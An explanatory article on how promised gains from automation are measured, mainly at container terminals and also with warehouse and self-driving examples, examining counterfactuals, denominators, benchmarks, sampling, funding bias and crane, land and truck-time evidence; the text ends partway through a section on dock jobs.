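# Do the gains that automation vendors promise show up in independent measurements?

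## How a promised gain becomes a measured number

Automation is the use of machines and software to do some or all of the work that people used to do. Its sellers promise that the work will go faster, cost less and injure fewer people. Many of the companies that run the machines promise the same, because a reputation for speed or safety helps them win customers and permits. A vendor claim is a statement of benefit from either party. A study is independent if at least one of its data, choice of measure, analysis or funding comes from someone other than the party making the claim. Container ports, warehouses and automated driving have long records of vendor claims and independent studies, which often disagree.

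McKinsey's *The future of automated ports* draws on the consulting firm's 2017 survey of more than 40 port managers, equipment suppliers and academics. Respondents expected automation to raise productivity by 10 to 35%, but reported that automation had so far lowered it by 7 to 15%. Both figures are opinions from people in or near the industry. Measuring the gain requires several decisions, each of which can change its size or even its sign.

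### What would have happened anyway

A gain is the difference between what happened with the machine and what would have happened at the same place and time without it. Nobody can observe the second outcome, called the counterfactual, so every measured gain includes an estimate of it.

In an invented example, a company has two warehouses, North and South, and each packed 36,000 orders a week last year. North buys a packing robot and a year later packs 48,000, so the robot's seller can truthfully advertise a rise of one third. But South, which bought nothing, now packs 45,000 because customers ordered more. If North would have grown as South did, it would have reached 45,000 without the robot, and the robot added only 3,000 orders, just under 7%. If South's growth came partly from a better manager hired that year, 45,000 is the wrong estimate of what North would have packed without the robot,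 and the 7% gain is wrong too.

A dispute over dock work in Los Angeles and Long Beach depends on the same point. Two container terminals there automated after 2015. *Terminal Automation in Southern California* (Nacht and Henry, 2022) found that paid hours for union dockworkers at those two terminals rose 31.5% between 2015 and 2021, compared with 13.9% at the ports' other terminals. *Someone Else's Ocean* (Flaming and Burns, 2022) calculated that automation eliminated 572 full-time-equivalent jobs a year at the same two terminals in 2020 and 2021. Michigan Public (2022) reported that employers laid off no union dockworkers in those years.

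All of this can be true at once. Nacht and Henry also write that the two terminals more than doubled the number of containers they processed. Since hours rose by only 31.5%, each container must have taken at least a third less dock labour than before. If the same cargo would have come without automation, conventional equipment would have needed far more hours to move it, so automation prevented hiring that would otherwise have happened. A figure for jobs eliminated assumes this is the case. If the cargo came only because automation made room for it, the extra hours are new work. Nacht and Henry argue for this second reading because, they say, the two ports have almost no land left to expand on and were already losing cargo to rivals.

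### Four choices behind a reported gain

Once the counterfactual is settled, someone still has to choose the measure, which is what to count. Suppose 5% of North's 48,000 orders leave with the wrong item, against 1% of South's 45,000. North then leads by 7% on orders packed, but by only a little over 2% on orders packed correctly (45,600 to 44,550). A measure is misleading when it counts something easy to count, such as orders packed, in place of what matters, such as orders packed correctly.

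*When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation* (Lin, Guo and colleagues, 2026) gives an example from automated driving. California required companies testing self-driving cars to report their disengagements, the times when the car's automated mode gave up control or the test driver took it back. A low figure may reflect a capable car or easy streets. The state's motor vehicle department treats the reports as records of each company's own activity, not as a safety ranking, though readers have often used them as one.

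The next choice is the exposure, the quantity that goes under the line when a count becomes a rate. Say both warehouses open for 100 hours a week. Faults stop North's line for 20 of them. North pays for 800 hours of packers' time and 400 hours of technicians' time, while South pays for 1,125 hours of packers and needs no technicians. The same week's output then supports four different claims:

| Orders packed per… | North (robot) | South (no robot) | North's lead |
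|---|---|---|---|
| hour the line was running | 600 | 450 | 33% |
| hour the warehouse was open | 480 | 450 | 7% |
| packer's hour | 60 | 40 | 50% |
| paid hour, technicians included | 40 | 40 | none |

None of these figures is false. A manager short of packers might care most about the third, and whoever pays the wages about the fourth. A claim becomes misleading when it leaves out the denominator. Nacht and Henry write that the automated terminals processed containers up to twice as fast as conventional ones, but the chart behind this claim plots containers (in twenty-foot units) per hour of union labour. A terminal that moved containers at the old pace with half the workers would score just as well, though its ships would leave no sooner. The count of paid hours also leaves out mechanics, whose work automation might be expected to increase.

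A rate means little until it is compared with another rate, called the benchmark. North gained 33% against its own past, 7% against South, and 20% against a brochure's "industry average" of, say, 400 orders per opening hour. The best benchmark differs from the automated site only in the automation, and finding one in practice means looking for other differences and removing them. *RAVE Checklist* (Scanlon, Teoh and colleagues, 2024), a set of fifteen recommendations for comparing driverless cars with human drivers, describes two ways to do this. If the automated car keeps to city streets, researchers can drop motorway driving from the human figures. If it spends a little time on motorways, they can work out how many crashes human drivers would have had with the same mix of roads. In the warehouses, the equivalent is to compare North and South only on the kinds of goods that both pack, or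 to reweight South's figures to North's mix of goods.

The last step is choosing the sample, meaning which sites, users and dates to include. Suppose the seller has ten customers, and careful measurement at all ten would show results from a 7% loss to a 7% gain, with an average of zero. A brochure about North would contain no false figures but would still mislead an eleventh customer. Leaving out the first three months, when the robot kept jamming, or counting only the packers who finished the training would have a similar effect. These distortions are selection effects, which statisticians can write as a separate term added to the true effect. According to The Hechinger Report's *The dark side of education research*, the reading specialist Timothy Shanahan recalled a trial of a reading programme in which the researchers dropped struggling pupils who did not complete it. The comparison group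 kept its weak readers' low scores, so the programme looked better than it was.

### Rates, ratios and chance

A rate is a count divided by an exposure, usually scaled to a convenient size. To calculate workplace injury rates, the US Bureau of Labor Statistics multiplies the number of cases by 200,000, roughly the hours that 100 full-time employees work in a year, and divides by the hours actually worked. In the bureau's example, a fictitious firm with 7 cases in 400,000 hours has a rate of 3.5.

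Injuries can happen anywhere in a warehouse, so the example now uses the hours worked by everyone in the building. Over a year, North records 10 injuries in 500,000 hours and South records 15 in 375,000, which gives rates of 4.0 and 8.0 injuries per 200,000 hours. Dividing the automated site's rate by the benchmark's gives a rate ratio of 0.5, so North's injury rate is 50% lower. Comparing only the injury counts would give a reduction of one third.

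Miles per crash sounds better in an advertisement than crashes per mile, but equal gains in miles per crash can correspond to different reductions in the crash rate. Scanlon and colleagues compare two hypothetical self-driving systems with their benchmarks. One drives 1 million miles per crash against a benchmark of 750,000, and the other drives 500,000 against a benchmark of 250,000. Both go 250,000 miles further between crashes than their benchmarks, but the first has 25% fewer crashes per mile and the second has 50% fewer.

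Counts also vary by chance, so even if nothing changed at North, next year's count would probably not be 10. *Implementation of New Data Presentation Standards for Rates and Counts for Mortality*, a report on US death statistics by Kochanek, Murphy and colleagues, treats even a complete count as one of many results that the same circumstances could have produced. For rare events it uses the Poisson distribution, in which the typical scatter of a count (its standard error) is the square root of the count. A 95% confidence interval, a range built to contain the true value about 95 times in 100, is then roughly the count plus or minus twice its square root (the exact multiplier is 1.96).

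For 100 injuries the range is 80 to 120, or 20% either way. For North's 10 injuries it is 3.7 to 16.3, or 63% either way. Kochanek and colleagues advise that the rule works well from about 100 events upward. Below that, the true range is lopsided because a count can't fall below zero. A table of more exact limits from the CDC, the US public health agency, gives 4.8 to 18.4 for 10 events. With no events, the rule fails because it gives zero plus or minus zero, while the more exact method still allows for up to 3.7 expected events. A system with no recorded deaths has therefore not shown a death rate of zero, and how low a rate its record supports depends on its exposure.

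Chance affects both injury rates, so it also affects their ratio. The usual approximation uses the natural logarithm of the ratio, which has a standard error of √(1/10 + 1/15), or 0.41, for the two warehouses. Going 1.96 standard errors either way and converting back gives a range for the ratio from 0.22 to 1.11. The data are therefore consistent with the robot cutting injuries by more than three quarters or raising them by about a tenth. With ten times the hours and ten times the injuries, the ratio would still be 0.5, but the range would shrink to between 0.39 and 0.64, and chance would no longer be a plausible explanation for the whole difference. The range accounts only for chance, so if the benchmark is wrong, the ratio will be wrong too, even when millions of hours of data make the range narrow.

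### Who produced the number

Published figures on automation deserve different amounts of trust depending on their source. A forecast is made before there are results to measure. Navis, which sells software to port terminals, asked more than 75 of its own customers what productivity and cost improvements they projected, according to Supply Chain Management Review's *Global Port Terminals Continue to Weigh Significant Benefits of Automation, Says Survey*. A vendor case study reports actual results, but from a site the vendor picked. An operator's own statistics can cover every site or vehicle it runs, which removes that kind of selection, but the operator decides what counts as an event. In a commissioned study, an interested party pays outside researchers. Nobody with a stake in the result pays for or runs an outside study, though the researchers may still need the industry's data.

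These labels are rough, and it is more useful to ask who collected the data behind a figure, who chose the measure, who did the analysis and who paid. Nacht is a professor of public policy at Berkeley and Henry founded a container-tracking company, so people outside the terminals did the analysis. The dockworkers' employers paid for the study, which their Pacific Maritime Association commissioned, according to the association's *Summary* (2022). Much of the data came from the association and the two ports.

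Critics of automation have interests too. The dockworkers' union funded the study by Flaming and Burns. It appeared on June 30, a day before the labour contract expired and more than a month after the employers' study, according to *Port Automation Hurts Economy, Says Study Funded by Longshore Union* in Transport Topics. Flaming told the publication that the union had no say in the content, and there is no evidence that it did. Still, he and Burns recommend a fee on new automated equipment to offset the cost of lost jobs, and they state as fact that automated ports are 7 to 15% less productive, the same range that McKinsey had gathered from survey answers. A California state body commissioned Justie, Koonse and colleagues (2024) to study the same ports, and for *Automation and the Future of Dockwork* they worked with a panel that included both the union and the employers.

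The best evidence on how much a study's funder affects its results comes from education. *Effect Sizes Larger in Developer-Commissioned Studies than in Independent Studies* (Wolf, Morrison and colleagues, 2020) compared evaluations of school programmes in a US government archive of vetted research. For the same programme, studies that the developer had run or funded, including those by outside teams it had hired, found effects 1.7 times as large as independent studies did. The cause of the gap is uncertain, though the paper found some evidence that developers withhold disappointing results. The Hechinger Report adds that developers often write their own tests, which closely match what their product teaches. The 1.7 figure should not be used to discount claims about cranes or robots, but any seller could bias a study in the same ways, by designing its own measure or trimming the sample.

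Independent evaluators may lack the data they need or have to rely on interested parties for it. Lin and colleagues point out that the operator of an automated system usually has the fullest record of its mileage, its logs and the circumstances of its failures. Without those records, an outsider may be able to count crashes but not calculate a crash rate. For *Port Infrastructure* (2024), auditors from the US Government Accountability Office, which serves Congress, visited ports, chose their own questions and did their own analysis. They had no stake in the outcome, but the information they analysed came from ports, terminal operators, equipment makers and unions. A few operators told them that automated equipment stacked containers more densely and so increased capacity. Others said that it moved containers more slowly than the equipment it replaced.

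## Container terminals: do automated ones load ships faster?

A ship's time in port depends largely on the quay cranes, the tall cranes beside the water that lift containers on and off. The usual measure of their speed is moves per hour, the number of containers one crane loads or unloads in an hour. Four cranes handling 5,000 containers need 50 hours at 25 moves per hour each, and about 36 hours at 35. Sellers of terminal automation promise shorter stays, but most of their equipment works in the yard behind the quay cranes.

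### From ship to truck

Dockworkers on deck unlock an import container from the one below it. A quay crane lifts it ashore, and a vehicle carries it to the yard, where another crane stacks it among thousands of others. When a truck comes for it, the yard crane retrieves it, sometimes after moving the containers on top of it. An export container makes the same journey in reverse.

Operators have automated stacking more often than any other step. The Port of Los Angeles staff report *Container Terminal Automation* (2014) describes the usual layout. Long blocks of containers, mostly eight to ten wide and up to five high, stand perpendicular to the quay. Two cranes run on the same rails over each block, one serving the ships and the other serving trucks, which back into bays at the landward end. The cranes work without a driver for most of each job. According to GAO, when a job needs a human,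 a remote operator guides the container through its last few inches.

Driverless vehicles can replace the tractors and trailers that move containers between the quay and the yard. Some are flat platforms, which need one crane to load them and another to unload them. Others, called shuttle carriers or straddle carriers, stand over a container and pick it up themselves. The design affects how quickly a ship can be unloaded, because a quay crane can set a container on the ground for a straddle carrier and go straight back for the next one, but has to wait if it is serving platforms and none has arrived.

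Work on and beside the ship has changed least. Justie and colleagues describe crane operators who have moved from a cab high above the dock to an office, where they still control each move with a joystick and video monitors. Dockworkers also told the researchers that lashing, or securing containers on deck, is among the hardest tasks to automate. No terminal had completely automated its quay cranes, according to HANSA's *Case for port automation not entirely convincing* (2021), which summarises a report by the International Transport Forum, a transport policy body linked to the OECD. The few terminals that had introduced remote operation had mixed results for productivity.

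Port Economics, Management and Policy's *Automated Container Terminals, 2025* counts 76 terminals with some automated handling, or 9.0% of the world's roughly 850 main container terminals. They are larger than average, so they cover 14.7% of the terminal land. Fifty are semi-automated, meaning only the stacking yard is driverless. The other 26 also have driverless transport between quay and yard, which makes them fully automated in the usual sense, and some of these have remote-controlled or automated quay cranes as well. Sources define "fully automated" differently. PortEconomics uses the term only if the quay cranes are remotely operated too, and the International Transport Forum wrote in 2021 that no fully automated terminal existed. A finding about "fully automated" terminals may therefore concern a few dozen sites or none, depending on the definition.

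### What the equipment was meant to do for ships

A quay crane loses time whenever it has no container to load or nowhere to put the one it has just lifted. Automation is supposed to remove some of those waits. Driverless machines don't stop for shift changes, and software can plan the work of cranes and vehicles together. In quiet hours, stacking cranes can move containers for the next ship to the end of the block nearest the water, so each has a shorter trip when the ship arrives.

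Estimates of the gain from automation have usually been generous. In an article about the automated TraPac terminal in Los Angeles and a similar one in Long Beach, Fortune (2018) reported that digital technology and automation could cut ships' time in port and raise productivity by up to 30% "by some estimates". IT Supply Chain's *Navis Customers Report Eagerness to Automate Terminal Operations* describes a survey by the software company Navis of 54 of its own customers, in which 70% of terminals thought automation could raise operational productivity by 15% or more. A textbook by Rodrigue, Notteboom and Pallis says automation was generally expected to raise productivity by up to 30% and cut operating expenses by 25 to 50%, but that neither has happened.

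At TraPac, such a promise was hard to test beforehand. The terminal's plan called for 40 stacking cranes fed by driverless shuttles, with part of the site staying conventional. Port staff reviewed the public research and concluded that they could not produce a reliable cost-benefit analysis. Competing terminal operators keep their costs and business plans confidential, and the gain would depend on how well the systems ran in practice as well as on what they could do in theory.

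Secrecy also limited the port's survey of automated terminals elsewhere. It estimated 63,000 lifts per quay crane in 2011 for Euromax, an automated terminal on Rotterdam's Maasvlakte, and 87,000 for Hamburg's automated Altenwerder terminal. Each terminal's volume was proprietary, so staff divided the whole port's traffic among its terminals by land area. If Euromax had made twice as many lifts per crane as its neighbours, the estimate would have missed most of the difference. Annual lifts per crane also depend mainly on demand, according to the report, so a fast crane with few ships to serve will have a low total.

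The Pacific Maritime Association makes the boldest claim for the two Southern California terminals, that they have at times processed containers more than twice as fast as conventional terminals. That rate is per hour of union labour, so it does not measure how long a ship waited.

### McKinsey's survey and other crane rates

The most quoted figures come from a 2017 McKinsey survey. Respondents expected automation to cut operating expenses by 25 to 55%, but reported cuts of 15 to 35%. They also reported that productivity fell by 7 to 15% instead of rising.

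McKinsey also estimated that a newly built automated terminal justifies its price only if its operating expenses are 25% lower than a conventional terminal's, or if its productivity is 30% higher and its operating expenses are 10% lower. Some of the reported savings exceed 25%. But a terminal that saves 30% on expenses and handles 10% fewer containers loses part of the benefit, and McKinsey found that returns on capital at some automated ports were up to one percentage point below the industry norm of about 8%.

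The cost figures, like the productivity figures, are opinions. More than three quarters of the respondents were senior executives or managers, but the article does not say how many had run an automated terminal or how they worked out their percentages. The equipment suppliers among them had no obvious reason to report disappointing productivity, so the answers are some evidence of a loss, but they don't establish its size.

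One executive of a global port operator told McKinsey that quay cranes at fully automated terminals averaged in the low 20s of gross moves per hour, while at many conventional terminals the figure was in the high 30s. If those figures were 22 and 38, the automated cranes were 42% slower, a gap several times as large as the 7 to 15% in the survey. The executive's gap may be larger than the survey's partly because it compares the average for all fully automated terminals with the figure for "many" conventional ones, which may be the better ones.

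Later writers have treated the survey as firmer than it is, without saying that its figures are opinions. Justie and colleagues refer to "observed productivity losses" of 7 to 15% at automated ports. *The Impact of Automation on the Efficiency of Port Container Terminals* (Tsagkaris and Moschovou, 2025) cites McKinsey for an 11% drop in efficiency, the midpoint of the survey's range.

Supply Chain Dive summarised an analysis by the credit-rating agency Moody's, which put automated terminals at 25 to 30 crane moves per hour and conventional ones at 30 to 40. At the midpoints of those ranges, cranes at automated terminals are 21% slower. *Robots On the Loading Dock* reports that remote-controlled quay cranes in Rotterdam handle at most 30 containers an hour, which matches the top of Moody's range for automated terminals.

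The best results come from China. USC Dornsife's *Automated Container Terminals* cites research by Li, Seo and Ha on the 20 busiest Chinese ports, where automated quay cranes moved as many as 39.6 containers an hour from ship to shore. That would be 32% faster than the "established optimum" it gives for human-operated cranes, 30 movements an hour, but equal to or only slightly above McKinsey's figure in the high 30s. The units may also differ, because some quay cranes lift two containers in one movement.

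| Source | Automated, per hour | Conventional, per hour | What the figures are |
|---|---|---|---|
| McKinsey | low 20s | high 30s | One executive's estimate |
| Supply Chain Dive | 25–30 | 30–40 | Ranges from Moody's |
| USC Dornsife | up to 39.6 | 30 | Best Chinese result against a stated human optimum |

The Chinese figure shows that a quay crane at an automated terminal can be fast, but it is a maximum. It doesn't show how fast cranes are at a typical automated terminal, or how fast the same port's cranes would have been with drivers in them. McKinsey ran its survey just before Shanghai opened a fully automated terminal, so respondents could not have taken that terminal into account.

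### Comparisons across many ports

A crane rate from one terminal reflects its ships, workforce and other conditions as well as its automation. Researchers have tried to isolate the effect of automation by comparing many terminals. The largest review is *Container Port Automation*, a report from the OECD's International Transport Forum that HANSA summarised. *Container Port Automation* has an inventory of 53 automated terminals and concludes that automated ports are "generally not more productive than their conventional counterparts". A port's organisation, location and size mattered more. HANSA's summary gives no figure for the difference in productivity, and according to the report, operators seldom publish evaluations of their automation projects.

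The Forum's staff had earlier been more hopeful. When Port Technology's *The Top 10 Ports for Berth Productivity* listed the ports where ships received the most crane moves per hour, the Forum's Olaf Merk cited automation, customer base and location as explanations. The ranking alone doesn't separate the effects of these factors. Large new terminals attract the biggest ships, and an operator can put more cranes to work on a big ship, so a port can lead the list even if its individual cranes aren't fast.

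Genís Majoral and Sergi Saurí of CENIT, a transport research centre in Barcelona, reached a conclusion close to the Forum's. According to CIMNE's *No evidence to show automated container terminals are more productive* (2023), they combined published research, interviews, a comparison of productivity rates and the World Bank's port index. They found no good evidence that automated terminals outperform staffed ones, and many cases in which they did worse, though automation might still lower operators' costs. Semi-automated terminals had better handling times than fully automated ones, which also have a driverless link between the yard and the quay crane.

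CENIT produced an earlier report on the subject on behalf of the International Transport Workers' Federation and the International Dockers' Council, both of which represent dockworkers, according to the federation's *Independent study by CENIT warns of problems with automation*. That report also found no productivity gain from full automation. Because the sponsors had a stake in the answer, support from other sources is useful, and the International Transport Forum, whose members are governments, provides some.

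The statistical studies use data envelopment analysis, which compares each port with blends of other ports that have no more land, quay or cranes. A port scores 1 if no blend handles more containers, and 0.5 if it handles half as many as its best blend. Researchers then use regression, which estimates how one quantity varies with several others at once, to see whether automated ports score higher.

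Ghiara and Tei, whose 2021 study Tsagkaris and Moschovou cite, followed these two steps. They found that a port's coastal region explained more of its efficiency than its automation did, with technology the second influence. They could not include labour in the comparison. Tsagkaris and Moschovou describe the result once as evidence that automation is a key factor and once as evidence that it does not work alone, and the finding is consistent with both.

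Tsagkaris and Moschovou compared 20 ports around the Mediterranean, each with at least 800,000 twenty-foot units of traffic in 2023. The inputs were quay length, terminal area, quay cranes and yard cranes, and the output was annual container traffic. They then gave each port an automation score between 0 and 1 based on five criteria: advanced automation systems, investment in machinery and automated processes, AI in port services, participation in research on sustainability and innovation, and automated container handling. Only the last criterion deals directly with driverless cranes and vehicles. Alexandria is in the more advanced group because of its terminal software, automated gates, electronic documents and digital monitoring.

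The regression gave the automation score a negative coefficient, −0.0399 in one version and −0.0832 in the other. The variables were standardized, so a port one standard deviation (a typical distance from the average) higher on automation had an efficiency score about 0.04 or 0.08 lower, on a scale that runs up to 1. Neither coefficient is marked as statistically significant in the published results; only the intercept, the model's starting value, is. With 20 ports, a gap this small could easily come from chance.

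Tsagkaris and Moschovou say they interpret the signs and sizes of the coefficients instead of relying on p-values, the usual test of whether chance could explain a result. But when a coefficient can't be told apart from zero, its sign carries little information. The published efficiency scores average 0.71 for the nine ports that the paper rates as more advanced and 0.76 for the other eleven, a small difference given that individual ports range from 0.40 to 1. The study therefore does not show that automation harms efficiency, and it does not support the promise that automation helps. It also measures annual traffic for a given stock of equipment, so a port that unloads ships quickly but receives few of them would score badly.

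The World Bank's Container Port Performance Index records how long container ships spend in port, and it is the measure closest to what shipping lines care about. India Shipping News' *Fifth Edition of Container Port Performance Index 2020-2024* describes the latest edition. The ranking does not isolate the effect of automation. S&P Global notes that US ports trail foreign ones in automated equipment and that none of them is among the 50 best performers, but US ports also differ in working hours, in the size of their ship calls and in their links to the interior. The index also ranks whole ports, which can contain both automated and conventional terminals. The ranking of Los Angeles, for example, reflects all seven of its container terminals, two of which have some automation.

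Justie and colleagues note that ranking ports is also difficult because automated equipment does different work at different kinds of port. Ships at Los Angeles and Long Beach unload most of their cargo in a single call, which takes days. At a transshipment port such as Singapore, where containers are transferred between ships, each call moves only part of the load. Researchers disagree about which kind of port suits automated equipment better.

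In June 2023, the US Government Accountability Office (GAO) searched several databases for studies published since 2018 about ports that had introduced automation, and found too few to support broad conclusions. It also sought data on the technology's effects, but reported that "such data were not available". Its remaining evidence came from interviews with operators at nine of the twelve US terminals it had selected and officials at four of ten foreign ports, who gave conflicting accounts of performance.

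### Why a faster yard need not mean a faster ship

The equipment that terminals automate most is in the yard, and the ship waits for the whole chain. A standard formula gives the effect of speeding up one part of a job on the time for all of it. Computer engineers call it Amdahl's law. If the improved part accounts for a share p of the total time and becomes s times as fast, the whole becomes faster by a factor of

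1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

The term 1 − p is the time that stays the same, and p/s is what is left of the part that improved.

In a recent vendor claim, *YILPORT Gebze boosts RTG productivity*, Strong (2026) reports that the port operator YILPORT raised moves per hour by 21% within three months for the 31 rubber-tyred yard cranes it already owned at its Gebze terminal in Turkey. YILPORT installed software from the company Kaleris that recommends which crane should take which job, to cut empty travel and idle time.

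The article gives no figure for ships. Suppose, only for the arithmetic, that yard cranes determine 30% of the time it takes to load and unload a ship. Making that part 1.21 times as fast would cut it from 30% to 24.8% of the original total, so the whole job would take 94.8% as long. The ship's moves per hour would rise by about 5.5%, and a ship that needed 24 hours would leave about an hour and a quarter earlier.

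| Share of ship time that yard cranes govern | Rise in the ship's moves per hour |
|---|---|
| 10% | 1.8% |
| 30% | 5.5% |
| 60% | 11.6% |
| 100% | 21% |

If the share were 30%, even yard cranes that worked instantly would raise the ship's rate by only 43%. The cranes would have to be more than four times as fast to produce, on their own, the 30% productivity gain in McKinsey's break-even condition. Under the same assumption, yard cranes that were 20% slower would cut the ship's rate by 7%, so a modest slowdown in the yard would be enough to produce a loss of the size that McKinsey's respondents reported.

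The share is harder to determine than the formula suggests, because the steps in a terminal overlap. If the quay cranes can handle 35 containers an hour, the vehicles 30 and the yard cranes 25, with no room to store containers between steps, the whole chain runs at 25. Speeding up the yard cranes by 21% takes them just past 30, and the vehicles then limit the chain to 30. If the quay cranes had been the slowest step from the start, the same improvement would not have loaded the ship any faster. An operator could find out which case applies by logging the reason each time a quay crane stops.

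In 2014, staff at the Port of Los Angeles similarly judged that berth length, more than the yard, limited how much cargo the port could ultimately handle, so automation did not appear likely to raise the long-term total. They still expected it to speed up cargo handling, especially for the largest ships.

The 21% is open to question even as a figure for the yard. YILPORT and Kaleris supplied it, and it compares Gebze with its own past over three months, not with a similar terminal. The article does not say whether the hours counted include the time a crane stands idle. If they do, more ship or truck arrivals in those months would have raised the rate without any new software, by shortening the gaps between jobs. Part of the gain may then come from busier cranes rather than quicker lifts. Busier cranes can still be worth having, as the terminal avoided buying more machines.

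### Young terminals, low volumes and steady work

Defenders of automation can fairly reply that new systems take time to settle. McKinsey writes that a normal project can generate 3,000 to 5,000 incident reports and needs months to stabilise, and that training experienced engineers can take up to five years. If so, a first-year measurement would understate what the terminal later achieves. Tsagkaris and Moschovou cite research on an adjustment period in which productivity may dip, and a survey of terminal operators by Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis, which found that the expected benefits generally arrived once the systems were running.

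Majoral and Saurí answer that the first automated terminal opened in Rotterdam in 1993 and that the same problems have persisted since. They blame technology that is not ready for the harsh, unpredictable conditions of a port. Justie and colleagues describe a multiyear automation programme at the Port of Auckland, in New Zealand, that ended after large falls in net productivity. A comparison that includes only terminals still running automated equipment leaves Auckland out and makes the technology look better than it was. Including young terminals has the opposite effect, because they pull the average down.

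Low volume is the other common explanation. Automated equipment is expensive, and a terminal with little cargo spreads that cost over few containers. The International Transport Forum found that automation suits terminals with a stable market and guaranteed traffic, and that terminals with fluctuating traffic do better with more flexible methods. Low volume explains poor returns on capital and low scores in studies that use annual traffic as the outcome. It explains low crane rates less well, because moves per hour cover the time a crane spends working a ship, so idle time between ships doesn't lower the rate.

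Moody's accepted that automated cranes make fewer moves per hour, but argued that consistent performance and the ability to run around the clock offset this. At Moody's midpoints, an automated crane making 27.5 moves per hour would make 660 in 24 hours. A conventional crane making 35 per hour would make 560 in a 16-hour day, which is about how long most US West Coast terminals worked in 2014 because of union rules, according to the Port of Los Angeles. The automated crane would therefore make 18% more moves per day. A conventional crane working 24 hours would make 840 moves, however, so much of the automated crane's advantage comes from the longer working day. A terminal with human lashers and quay crane operators needs their agreement to extend the day, whatever equipment it has in the yard.

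Predictability is useful even without faster loading, because a shipping line can plan around a stay of 40 hours more easily than one that may last 30 or 50. McKinsey's respondents reported fewer human-related disruptions and more predictable performance at automated ports, but also lower productivity. None of these studies measured how much the variation fell, which would require records of individual ship calls from before and after automation.

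Operators who know the equipment well continue to buy it. In April 2026 TraPac ordered nine more stacking cranes for Los Angeles and an upgrade of its existing ones to increase the terminal's capacity as demand grew, according to Maritime Professional's *ABB to Supply New Cranes, Systems Upgrade for Trapac Los Angeles Terminal* (2026). A company short of space can have good reason to place that order even if its ships leave no sooner.

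## Container terminals: labour, land, truck times and safety

Operators may automate a terminal to cut wage bills, fit more containers on the same land, shorten truck waits or reduce injuries, as well as to load ships faster. A terminal can improve on one of these goals and get worse on another, so whether automation appears to succeed depends on which goals are measured.

### What managers expected and what they say they got

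In 2021 Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis surveyed the operators of all 62 automated container terminals then running, and published the results in *Container Terminal Automation* (2023). They received replies from 32 terminals, 11 fully automated and 21 semi-automated. Respondents were usually chief executives, chief operating officers or managing directors. They scored a list of factors from 0 to 7 for importance in the decision to automate, then scored the benefits that followed on the same scale.

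| Factor | Importance in the decision | Benefit realised | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 3.63 | 4.59 | +0.96 |
| Emissions | 4.94 | 5.38 | +0.44 |
| Truck turn time | 4.66 | 5.03 | +0.37 |
| Labour cost | 5.38 | 5.44 | +0.06 |
| Safety | 6.28 | 6.28 | 0 |
| Consistent performance | 5.63 | 5.47 | −0.16 |
| Handling larger ships | 4.97 | 4.72 | −0.25 |
| Cost of handling each container | 5.94 | 5.63 | −0.31 |

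The largest shortfall was in the cost of handling each container. Twelve of the 32 managers had overestimated that benefit and seven had underestimated it. The average gap was still only 0.31 points, or ten points in total across the 32 terminals.

The two scores also measure different things, because rating a factor's importance is not the same as forecasting how much it will improve. A manager with plenty of land would rate land as unimportant to the decision, but the new yard might still hold more containers. The wording also changed, from limited land for expansion in the first question to increased land productivity in the second. The gap of nearly one point for land could therefore arise even if no one underestimated the improvement. The gaps for truck times and handling costs are easier to interpret because the wording stayed the same.

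The published results for emissions conflict. Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis write in their introduction that managers typically overestimated the reduction, but in their conclusion that the reduction exceeded expectations, as in the averages above. The conclusion's version also appears in the textbook Port Economics, Management and Policy and in a summary of their 2022 project report by PortEconomics, a research network to which all three belong. The introduction's version matches a chart in the article, in which 34% of terminals (11) had overestimated the benefit and 13% (four) had underestimated it.

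That chart is very hard to reconcile with the averages. A mean gain of 0.44 across 32 terminals is a total of about 14 points. If 11 terminals each lost at least one point, the four that gained would need 25 points between them, or more than six each on a seven-point scale. The chart probably has the two shares swapped, and the version in the conclusion is better supported.

Every respondent answered for a terminal that had automated, so the sample has no operators who studied the technology and decided against it. None of Australia's six automated terminals replied. Managers were also recalling what had mattered to them before they decided, sometimes years later and knowing the outcome. Some had since changed jobs or retired. Anyone who has spent hundreds of millions of dollars has a reason to remember the decision as a good one, even on a confidential form. These biases mostly push the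 benefit scores upward, so the admission that costs fell less than hoped deserves more weight than the high score for safety. The project's funding came from outside the terminals, with $60,000 from the Volvo Research and Education Foundation, according to METRANS, the transport research centre that hosted it.

### Land and truck times

Measured data also support the claim that automated terminals use land better. Nacht and Henry report that the two automated terminals in Southern California, TraPac and Long Beach Container Terminal, handled an average of 510 twenty-foot units per acre between January 2020 and February 2022, compared with about 350 at the conventional terminals at the same ports. Cargo per acre usually depends on how many ships call as well as on how tightly a terminal can stack containers. But at times during the pandemic, more than 100 ships were anchored waiting for a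 berth, so terminals had little reason to be idle, and the figures come closer to measuring capacity than they would in an ordinary year.

It is less clear how much of the 46% advantage came from driverless machines. Long Beach Container Terminal opened after a $1.4 billion investment in infrastructure, and a newly built terminal with drivers might also have beaten its older neighbours. Knatz, Notteboom and Pallis credit the main gains in land use to the accompanying software, which keeps more of the stack slots in use, and not necessarily to the equipment itself.

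The usual measure for trucks is turn time, the minutes a truck spends at the terminal. Automated stacks could shorten it, because the cranes can rearrange containers overnight for collection in the morning. They could also lengthen it, because the single crane at the truck end of each stack might not keep up with trucks arriving at the gate, as a 2014 survey for the Port of Los Angeles warned. In the 2021 survey, about a third of managers said they had underestimated the improvement in truck times, and only 6% said they had overestimated it.

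Measured truck times are scarce. Nacht and Henry credit automation with quicker truck visits but give no figures. The operator APM Terminals began automating part of Pier 400 in Los Angeles around 2021. Its *2025 Annual Impact Report* gives a turn time of 39 minutes there, which the company calls the fastest in the ports of Los Angeles and Long Beach. If that is right, Pier 400 is faster than the fully automated Long Beach Container Terminal, so the ranking doesn't show that more automation means shorter turn times.

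The company also says that it cut the turn time to 39 minutes while handling 62% more cargo than in 2023. That is a good result for truckers, but it is weak evidence about automation, because the data in the company's announcement, *Record performance and environmental progress at Pier 400*, run from 2023 to 2025 and so begin after the driverless machines arrived. A turn time can also leave out the queue on the road if it is measured from the gate. Testing the promise would require truck times, including the queue, from before and after each terminal automated, and the same figures for neighbouring terminals.

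### Three studies of dock jobs

Before TraPac finished automating its terminal at the Port of Los Angeles, port staff estimated how much dock work automation would remove. Union and company representatives agreed that the terminal would probably need 40 to 50% fewer longshore workers. Driverless carriers cut the workers needed per quay crane by about 53%, and automated stacking cut those needed per yard crane by 85%, but the overall reduction was smaller because part of the site was to stay conventional. TraPac's cargo in 2011 had required the equivalent of 400 full-time workers, so the estimated loss was 160 to 200 jobs. The company had hired more than 40 extra mechanics, which offset some of the loss.

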